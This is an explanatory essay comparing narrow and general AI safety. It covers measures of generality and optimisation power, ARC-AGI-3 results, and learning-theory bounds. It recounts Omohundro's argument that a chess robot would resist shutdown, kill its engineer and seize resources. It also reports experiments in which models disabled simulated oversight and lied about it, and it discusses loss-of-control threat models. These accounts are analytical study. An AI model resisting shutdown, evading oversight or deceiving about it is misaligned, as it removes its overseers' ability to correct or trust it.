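# Whether narrow AI systems are safer than general ones, and what makes an optimiser weak

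## Narrow systems, general systems and the harms in question

A narrow AI system performs well on only one kind of task and cannot do others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. A general AI system can perform, or quickly learn to perform, a wide range of different tasks. Many people think narrow systems are safer. A related view in AI safety is that a system is more dangerous the wider the range of possible descriptions of the world it can consider, and the harder it searches for ways to get a result. On this view, a weak optimiser, which pushes only weakly towards its goal, is safer than a strong one, even when its goal is wrong.

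### Three systems

Stockfish is a chess program. Given a position, it looks ahead through millions of continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and returns a move. Programs like it have beaten the best human players for about twenty years. Stockfish's domain, meaning the situations it can represent and the actions it can take, consists of legal chess positions and moves, so it cannot play draughts. It also cannot represent its opponent, the computer it runs on or that computer's power supply.

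AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, uses a chemical description of a protein and the molecules around it to predict how their atoms are arranged in space. Biologists use such predictions in place of slow laboratory work. The program does not choose which protein to study, and it cannot run an experiment or write up the result.

Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, takes in text and images and returns text, including program code and commands that operate a computer. Anthropic reports that it scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a computer use test (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it also leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. Companies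 sell a single model of this kind for very different jobs. For example, Anthropic aimed the slightly older Opus 5.5 at long-running coding, research and office work (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026).

The limits of general systems are harder to state because they keep changing. At the end of 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed several things that most experts thought such systems could not do, including running a project for several days unaided, writing without false statements at very high reliability, and doing housework through a robot. Parts of that list are now out of date. PYMNTS reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model now sorts parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success, though a production line is more orderly than a kitchen. Fable 5.2 would almost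 certainly lose a game to Stockfish, but it can operate a computer, so it can download Stockfish and run it. Neither of the other two programs can do anything similar.

People who agree that narrow AI is safer sometimes disagree about which systems are narrow. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give chess as their example of a narrow domain and count self-driving cars as narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models trained to predict protein structure to other work, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing ring-shaped peptides. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build general AI, classes large language models as narrow AI, which would put Fable 5.2 in the same category as an image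 classifier. By the definition at the top of this section, Fable 5.2 is general and AlphaFold 3 is narrow, though broad for a narrow system, because all its tasks concern the shapes of molecules. Breadth comes in degrees, and there are several ways to measure it.

### How such systems come about

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training sets these weights. Developers run the network on an example, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous number of examples. Because nobody picks the weights one by one, nobody can tell just by reading them how the network will behave in a new situation. AlphaFold 3 is a neural network. Stockfish combines a search procedure that people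 wrote by hand with a small neural network that scores positions.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text. The task is formally narrow, but the text covers nearly every subject people write about, so a network that predicts it well has to learn something about most of them. Bengio and colleagues describe how training usually proceeds. Pre-training on text, and often on images and sound, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the model in post-training by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum.

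On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by adding software that passes its output to other programs and returns the results, so that it can plan, act and use the results to decide what to do next. Casper and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that plans towards goals and carries out tasks of many steps with little or no human oversight. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes an ordinary example: OpenAI's "dot" assistants can test an app on one of a user's computers, click through its interface and report where it breaks, while the user works on another. Autonomy is the capacity to choose and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. It is distinct from generality, although today's best-known agents have both.

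What an AI agent can do depends on the programs it can use, which developers call tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted about 4,900 public tools for agents in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026.

### Why a harmless goal can give reasons for harm

The best-known argument that an AI system could be dangerous whatever its purpose starts with a chess-playing robot. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened a much-cited paper by saying that such a robot sounds harmless but would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully (Omohundro, 2008).

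Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, spells out the steps. Suppose the robot ranks futures by how many games it wins against good players, and picks whatever action leads, on average, to the highest-ranked future. A future in which someone has unplugged it ranks very low because it wins no games there, so the robot has a reason to prevent the unplugging. If the engineer will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the engineer, since nothing in its ranking counts against murder. More computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to resist an upgrade that would teach it draughts, because draughts would take time away from chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the shutdown argument to a single line.

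The argument also applies to goals other than chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. He also thought that more intelligent agents were more likely to notice the reasons for pursuing these aims.

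The philosopher Christian Tarsney has tried to say exactly how much of this is true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent's future as a branching tree of choices and chance events. Each point t in the tree leaves open a set L(t) of lotteries, that is, of probability distributions over final outcomes. If the function u gives the agent's ranking of outcomes, the value of reaching t is that of the best lottery still open there:

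u(t) = max u(l), over all l in L(t)

In the simplest case, staying switched on leaves open every lottery that shutdown offers, since the agent could always switch itself off later, and adds others. Extra options never lower the value of the best one, so staying on is at least as good as shutdown whatever the agent's final goal, and better for many goals. In most real choices, however, each option opens some outcomes and closes others, and Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent aim can rank all the options an agent might face. He concludes that the thesis has a true core but may be of little use for predicting behaviour. He argues that it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

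David Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks the gap is wider. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that the literature tends to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last supports fears of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with most of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too. He suspects that systems trained on most of human writing will be more like him than like the chess robot. To test this, he gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible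 moral reasons.

That test is weak evidence, since a model may not behave as it says it would. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The instruction explains much of that behaviour, and the oversight was not real. Neither result refutes Thorstad's main point, that a reason to seek power is not yet a disposition to seek it regardless of the consequences, but together they make it hard to treat polite refusals as reassurance.

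The chess robot and Stockfish both aim to win chess games, but they have little else in common. The robot has a narrow goal but operates in an enormous domain. Its model of the world includes plugs, engineers and banks, and it can act on all of them. The argument therefore gives no reason to fear Stockfish, or to feel reassured about a general system because its assigned goal is small and boring.

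### Four kinds of harm

Whether narrow systems are safer than general ones depends on the harm in question. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions. A comparison of narrow and general systems needs to treat those two separately, because narrowness might protect against one but not the other.

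Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give three factors that would allow it: the system is able to undermine control, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. They judged that systems at the end of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, but noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it could lead to human extinction.

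Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. It is already happening, and Casper and colleagues point to steep growth in AI-assisted cyberattacks and in fake sexual images of real people.

An accident is unintended harm from a system that people can still switch off. It often happens because the system learned something other than what its makers wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a video game agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The mistake was harmless in a game, but a self-driving car is also a narrow system, and the same sort of mistake at a junction could kill someone.

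Lastly, many systems together can do harm even when none of them has failed. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on an online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, although national studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Agents built on the same underlying model may also all go wrong at once, though there is little evidence of this in real use. People can also slowly lose control by handing over one decision after another, even if no system escapes.

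### What "narrow is safer" can mean

The slogan bundles together four claims:

- The control claim: a narrow system is less likely to escape human control.
- The misuse claim: a narrow system is less useful to someone who means harm.
- The testing claim: a narrow system is easier to test before people rely on it.
- The world claim: a world with only narrow systems is safer than a world that also has general ones.

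People who say narrow AI is safer usually mean the control claim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the standard version, which is that experts believe narrow AI is much less likely to escape its guardrails because it has narrower objectives in a better-defined context. The paper uses this claim as background for a model of the race to general AI and does not test it. The chess robot shows that a narrow objective by itself guarantees very little, so the argument depends mostly on the better-defined context.

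The misuse claim has an obvious problem, since an attacker may need help with only one thing. A general system can help with every stage of a plan, including stages the attacker has not thought of, so breadth surely matters to some extent. But a model that is excellent at biology and very bad at everything else is more useful to a skilled, malicious biologist than a mediocre general one.

The claim that narrow systems are easier to test has its most direct support from people who have to approve systems for use. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws lessons from policing, attributes the safety of narrow tools largely to the conditions under which people build them: a bounded task, defined data, measurable outputs and decades of accumulated practice. It recommends that agencies prefer a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, but concedes that in many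 cases none will be. *How are AI agents used?* finds the same pattern in the tools that agents call. The risks of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency are plain, whereas a web browser can fetch either the file a user needs or malware. But a narrow system that is easy to test is not necessarily safe, since a thorough test may show that it is dangerous.

The world claim is about a whole society, so it can fail even if the other three hold. A thousand narrow systems, each easy to test and unable to escape, could together displace a profession or give one government complete surveillance of its citizens. The world claim could also fail if general systems were good at preventing harm from narrow ones.

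Arguments on all four claims often go wrong by comparing a strong general system with a weak narrow one. A spam filter is safer than Fable 5.2, but it is also far less capable, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is safer because it is narrow or because it is weak. A fair comparison would use a general system and a narrow one of equal strength, such as two that are equally good at finding security holes in software. "Equally good" needs careful definition, since strength has several meanings and two systems may match on only one task.

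Restrictions can also make a general system look narrow. TecAdmin notes that Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5.2 under a second name, Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Fable's extra safeguards block some outputs but do not make the underlying model narrower.

Three camps dominate the debate. Researchers who worry about loss of control, following Omohundro and Bostrom, fear capable general agents most and tend to see narrow systems as the tolerable alternative. Critics from AI ethics and safety engineering object to unscoped systems, those without a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a product that is supposed to do everything. A third group thinks misuse of narrow abilities is the nearer danger. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that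 loss of control depends on general AI, but predicts that the first society-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

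## What makes a system general

A system can be broad because it performs many different tasks, because it can consider many different descriptions of the world, or because it learns new tasks from little practice. In people these usually go together. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things, but we can't infer from a chess program's strength that it can learn anything else. A machine can have one kind of breadth without the others, and each kind affects safety differently.

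### Performance in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula. An environment here is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, where a reward is a number. Chess is an environment if winning earns the reward. An agent's score is

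Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments, including those with chance events, that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

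The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits gets about a billionth. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments weigh more, an agent that bets on the simpler rule does better on average.

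Nobody can compute this score exactly. Confirming K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes μ, but some shorter programs keep running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

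The formula can still rank some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. It scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it also depends on K.

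The weights are the most disputed part. Legg and Hutter admit that measuring description length in a different programming language can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decision making across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also make the score harder to use for judging danger, because most of the weight falls on very simple environments that nobody cares about. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much better than some learning algorithms. A system could have an unimpressive score and still be very good at everything that affects people.

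### Learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Chollet argues that generality only makes sense relative to a stated range of tasks, not on a single absolute scale, and that the range of human tasks is the only one we can sensibly use. People are specialists too, good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and close to helpless in four.

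Chollet also thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase it without making a system more general, either by programming in knowledge by hand or by adding training data. He describes a program that stores a vast number of situations, each with a suitable action, and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could play any video game well, yet it would have almost no ability to handle anything new. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

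Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge and its experience. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is

I = average over tasks T of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and w is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, p(C) is the probability of that course, and the sum runs over all such courses. The interesting part is the fraction:

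- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system received during training.
- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that one could not get from the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training data.

A system scores well on Chollet's measure if it solves tasks very unlike those it practised on (generalisation difficulty, G), starting with little built-in knowledge (priors, P) and using few examples (experience, E). Other things being equal, doubling P + E halves the score. Chollet defines P, E and G by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute the score exactly.

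*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that all of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The narrower point is enough for safety, because if a system learns quickly, what it can't do today is poor evidence of what it won't be able to do next month.

### Current models on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles meant to test this kind of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the third generation of the test, ARC-AGI-3. It puts the player in a turn-based puzzle game without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The score for each level is the number of actions a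 good first-time human player took divided by the number the system took, squared. If the human took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system gets 1%, so a system that tries everything scores poorly. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model the foundation tested scored below 1%.

Scores have risen very fast since then, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) says this puzzled the company because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (The Decoder) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the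 model summarise old material instead of cutting it off, Sol scored 38.3%.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

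Whether a harness is fair depends on whose learning the test is supposed to measure. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. An earlier experiment with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows why. With a hand-made harness, it scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the makers had done the learning rather than the model. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, mostly gives the model a better memory of its own work, which it seems fair to count as part of the system.

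Astra's results are strong evidence that a current system can learn small, unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. They are weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the score counts moves but not the computation behind each move or the enormous amount of training before the first one. Chollet's formula would put the relevant part of that training in the denominator, which would lower the system's measured efficiency.

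Developers can also train for a type of puzzle. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported much smaller gains on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

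### Generality and capability

An agent can get a middling average score by being decent at everything or by being very good at a few tasks and failing the rest. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposes distinguishing these cases by plotting how often an agent succeeds at each level of task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and how steeply the curve falls is its generality.

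Among agents with the same area under the curve, the one whose curve falls more steeply is more general. It succeeds at nearly everything up to a certain difficulty and then fails, whereas an agent with a gentler slope already fails at some of the easy tasks.

Their toy example is a grid of cells in which an agent has to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the chance that an agent wandering at random would get there. One agent reaches the goal only when it is nearby. Another reaches it only when it is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goal was usually there in training. With invented numbers, the nearby-goal agent might solve every grid up to difficulty 0.5 and none above it, while the upper-half agent might solve half the grids at every difficulty. The area is 0.5 for both, so they are equally capable, but the nearby-goal agent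 is more general.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with both capability and generality, because a more capable agent finds solutions that people did not anticipate and a more general one takes longer to check. But they also see a benefit in generality. A user who knows that an assistant handles all easy tasks can rely on it for them, whereas the upper-half agent would fail on a trivial grid without warning. This is a reasonable argument that, between two equally capable systems, the more general one may cause fewer accidents. Extending it to misuse or loss of control would require further argument.

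Their measure orders tasks by difficulty but does not record how much the tasks differ from one another, an important gap that they acknowledge. An agent that solves every grid gets the highest score for generality even if it can do nothing except navigate grids. A popular definition of intelligence in AI safety, efficient cross-domain optimisation, accounts for the variety of domains but goes back to combining it with strength.

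### What a system can consider

A hypothesis space is the set of descriptions of the world, or of a task, that a system can consider. It can be huge and still narrow in content. Stockfish's space contains only chess positions, though far more of them than the program could ever examine.

The hypothesis space of a neural network is harder to specify. Each setting of the weights gives a different rule for turning inputs into outputs. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that people often describe such networks as able to approximate any computable function, but that a network without loops is not Turing-complete, so it cannot carry out every computation that a general computer can. In practice, the network's size, its inputs, the training data and the training method narrow the range of rules it can learn much further. For example,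 a network that receives only chess boards cannot learn about the weather, though it might learn many strange ways to score a board.

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, has the broadest space of all because it includes every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Each new observation raises the relative weight of hypotheses that predicted it and eliminates any that ruled it out. The prediction is the weighted average of those that remain. After 2, 4, 6, 8, both the doubling rule and the long polynomial remain, along with infinitely many others, but 10 gets far more weight than 58. No computer can run the method exactly. AIXI adds a choice of actions to it.

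The risk of losing control depends more on what the space contains than on its size. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish systems that model the world around them, their own bodies, other agents, or their own minds. A system that can predict what people believe and intend is better able to cooperate with them and to deceive them. A system that includes itself in its model of the world can make plans that involve changing itself, which a chess engine cannot do.

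Taking such models away has drawbacks, however. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of DQN, a game-playing network that scored very well without any model of its world but could not anticipate whether an action would lead to the player's death. A robot with no model of physics can't predict whether it is about to break something. They also point out that limiting what a system can express limits the tasks it can do.

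### Why a broader space needs more evidence

A textbook result in the theory of machine learning connects the size of a hypothesis space with reliability. Suppose that a learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, |H| in number, and that one of them is correct. The learner sees m random examples and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its choice will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, as long as

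m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

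Setting ε = δ = 0.01 means requiring 99% confidence that the learner will be right at least 99% of the time. Roughly 1,850 examples suffice for 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, and roughly 69,800 suffice for 2^1000. The second space is 2^980 times larger but needs only about 38 times as many examples, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the size.

A learner with a broader hypothesis space needs more examples because more hypotheses fit the training data but differ elsewhere. If a task has ten possible inputs, each answered yes or no, there are 1,024 ways to answer all ten. When the space contains all of them, seven examples leave eight candidates. Four of these give yes and four give no on each of the three remaining inputs, so the learner has learned nothing about the inputs it has not seen. If the space is restricted to rules of the form "no up to some point in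 the list, yes from then on", there are only eleven candidates, and two examples, a no for the sixth input and a yes for the seventh, leave exactly one.

The game-playing agent that went to the coin's old spot had this problem. "Go to the coin" and "go to that place" fitted all its training equally well. The bound would not have helped, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and the researchers had moved the coin. A narrow domain helps here. The rules of chess don't change, so a chess program's test positions can resemble the ones it will meet in use. Testers can't count on this for a system with an open range of uses.

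For neural networks, the bound is much too pessimistic. An image classifier with 25 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^(800,000,000) possible settings, so even for an error rate of 25% the bound requires about 2.2 billion examples. Developers train useful classifiers of this size on about a million pictures. One reason for the gap is that many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the bound overcounts hypotheses. A more important reason is that the bound allows for a learner that might pick any hypothesis that fits the training data, including one that fails on new pictures, and training does not pick at random. Large networks can fit such hypotheses, since they can memorise pictures with randomly assigned labels, but when the labels make sense, training usually finds a hypothesis that does better on new pictures.

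The bound can be refined to account for such preferences. Each hypothesis is given a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and ln|H| is replaced by ln(1/weight) for the hypothesis the learner ends up choosing. If the weights are 2^(−K), a learner that settles on a rule 20 bits long needs the same 1,850 examples as before, even if its hypothesis space is infinite. So a learner with a broad hypothesis space can still be reliable, depending on which of the fitting hypotheses it favours. Nobody can yet say in detail what the training of a large network favours, so developers have networks that usually generalise well but no guarantee about when they won't.

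### Four awkward cases

The different notions of breadth give different verdicts on some familiar things.

| | Tasks performed | Descriptions it can consider | Learning new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | None; it follows fixed rules | None |
| Go program | Playing Go | Go positions | None after training |
| Tax accountant | Few at work, many elsewhere | Very many | Fast |
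| Language model fine-tuned to sort complaints | One | Probably many | Little, until someone retrains it |

A calculator is useful in almost every trade because arithmetic is general, but this does not make the calculator itself general. Chollet makes a similar point about sorting programs. If a programmer has proved that a program sorts every list correctly, then sorting a list it has not processed before does not show that it can generalise, because no list is new to it in the relevant sense.

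Generality can be assessed for a finished program or for the method that produced it. DeepMind used a single training method, AlphaZero, to make strong programs for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Each program is narrow, but the method is broader. Chollet's formula applies to the method, and he treats the finished program as its output. Someone who wants to know what a Go program might do now should look at the program itself, but the method is better evidence of what its owners might be able to do next year.

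An accountant is a general system with a narrow job. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. An accountant can likewise take up gardening or commit fraud without being reprogrammed. Her job description limits only what her employer asks of her, and the same is true of an AI system whose makers have merely assigned it one job.

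The language model is the hardest to classify. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples, here complaints and the departments that should handle them. If the fine-tuned model returns only the name of a department, it counts as narrow by range of tasks, the main feature that legal definitions of general-purpose models rely on. But most of what it learned from text may still be in its weights, and a developer could adapt it to another task with far less training than a new model would need. A Go program would have to be trained from scratch to sort complaints. Both systems are narrow in that they need retraining before they can do anything else, so it makes sense to ask how much retraining they need and who can do it.

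## What makes an optimiser strong or weak

Two chess programs with the same range of tasks can differ so much in strength that one beats the other almost every time. An optimiser is a process that reliably pushes outcomes towards the top of some ranking. Anyone who claims that weak optimisers are safer needs a way to measure their strength, and the best-known proposal measures it in bits.

### Optimisation power in bits

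The proposal comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes. He takes the outcome that the process reached, counts the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. This gives the size of the target that the process hit. Its negative logarithm to base 2 is the optimisation power:

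OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the shares soon become very small. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

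An outcome can score highly without being the best available. In a companion post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. The Corolla is heavily optimised, because almost none of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a vehicle. Engineers could still design a faster or safer car from the same atoms.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely by default, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) therefore replaces the count with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimiser. A score of 2 bits then means there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well by default. Because an action's outcome may be uncertain, its score is the average number of bits over the outcomes it might lead to.

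The score depends on knowing the ranking, and it is easy to invent one afterwards. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking string, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string and give it a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal only if doing so makes events easier to describe or predict. A goal that simply lists the thirty flips doesn't make them any shorter to describe. Thinking of Deep Blue as aiming to win does help, because it is much easier to predict that it will win a chess game than to predict its moves.

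### Efficiency and range

The number of bits measures a result but not the computation used to reach it. A comment under *Optimization* points out that, if computation doesn't matter, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Counting only what a system achieves before it is switched off partly answers this objection. If somebody will switch the system off in a year, and exhaustive search would take a thousand, the search achieves nothing in practice and scores accordingly. But then the score describes a program on a particular computer with a particular deadline, and it changes whenever one of these does.

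Optimisers with very different abilities can also get equal scores. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares finding the number that must be added to another to reach a given total with finding settings of many true-or-false switches that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. If each task has one right answer among a million candidates, solving either takes about 20 bits of optimisation power. But the first needs only one subtraction, while nobody knows a method that quickly solves all large puzzles of the second type.

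For these reasons, Yudkowsky doesn't equate intelligence with optimisation power. In *Optimization* he suggests dividing the power by the resources used, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* he also considers the range of domains, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Two other definitions each include only one of these conditions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, is about achieving goals with limited resources, while Legg and Hutter's is about achieving them in a variety of environments.

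Two chess programs illustrate efficiency. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports games between AlphaZero and the 2016 version of Stockfish. Both programs looked ahead from the current position. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and scored them with rules written by people. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 per second, because it used a neural network to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning.

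In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

By positions examined, AlphaZero was far more efficient. Other ways of counting make the comparison less clear:

- **Hardware.** Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. AlphaZero had 44 cores and four chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Silver and colleagues note that each program ran on the hardware its makers had designed it for.
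- **Preparation.** AlphaZero trained for about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips producing practice games. Stockfish needed no such training, but it drew on decades of human work on chess programs.
- **Human players.** Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat. By that count people are more efficient than either program, though they would lose to both.

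Dividing bits by resources can mislead even when everyone agrees on the resource. A process that picks at random and keeps the best result reaches about 10 bits after a thousand tries and about 20 after a million. Its bits per try fall 500-fold, although the method hasn't changed. Comparing two systems' results on the same budget is more informative, as is comparing the budgets they need for the same result. The match with reduced thinking time roughly made the second comparison, since it showed how much time AlphaZero could give up and still win.

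### Distance from a base distribution

Another way to measure strength is to ask how much a process changes the probabilities of outcomes. Let p be the base distribution and q the distribution with the optimiser at work. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log₂(q(x)/p(x)), summed over all outcomes x

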